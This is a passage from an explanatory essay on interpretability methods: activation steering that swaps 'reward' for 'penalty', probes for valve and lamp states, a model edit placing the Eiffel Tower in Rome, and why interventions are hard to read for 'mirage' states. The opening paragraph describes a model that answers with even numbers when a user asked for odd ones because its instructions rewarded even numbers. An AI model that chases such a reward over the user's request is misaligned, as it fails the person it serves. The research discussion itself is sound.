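Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had a smaller effect. Because "penalty" was not itself the predicted output, the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the situation.

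The engineer could make similar predictions about the valve. Suppose a probe finds a state that is high when the supply valve is closed. If the engineer lowers it while the picture stays the same, the model should report that the supply valve is open and predict flow through the supply pipe. Its report on the drain valve shouldn't change. If only the word "closed" changes to "open", the edit may have altered only the wording. Chalmers describes a partial success in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

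A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the engineer may have changed the wrong layer, or the model may store the same information in several places. For mirages, even a successful intervention would be hard to recognise, which is why *Mirage Probes* did not confirm its probes with interventions. If an engineer switched off a supposed mirage state and the model still answered "closed", the model might now be reading the lever in the picture or still be guessing. The engineer would also have to swap the picture to see whether the answer now changed with it.

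An intervention also tests only the path from the state to the answer. In the lamp example, lowering the state changes the report to "open" whether the state follows the lamp or the valve. To tell which it follows, the engineer would have to change one without the other, either in the picture or in the room. For example, the mechanic could unscrew the bulb while the valve is open and the lamp is lit. If the state then goes high and the model reports that the valve has closed, the state follows the lamp.
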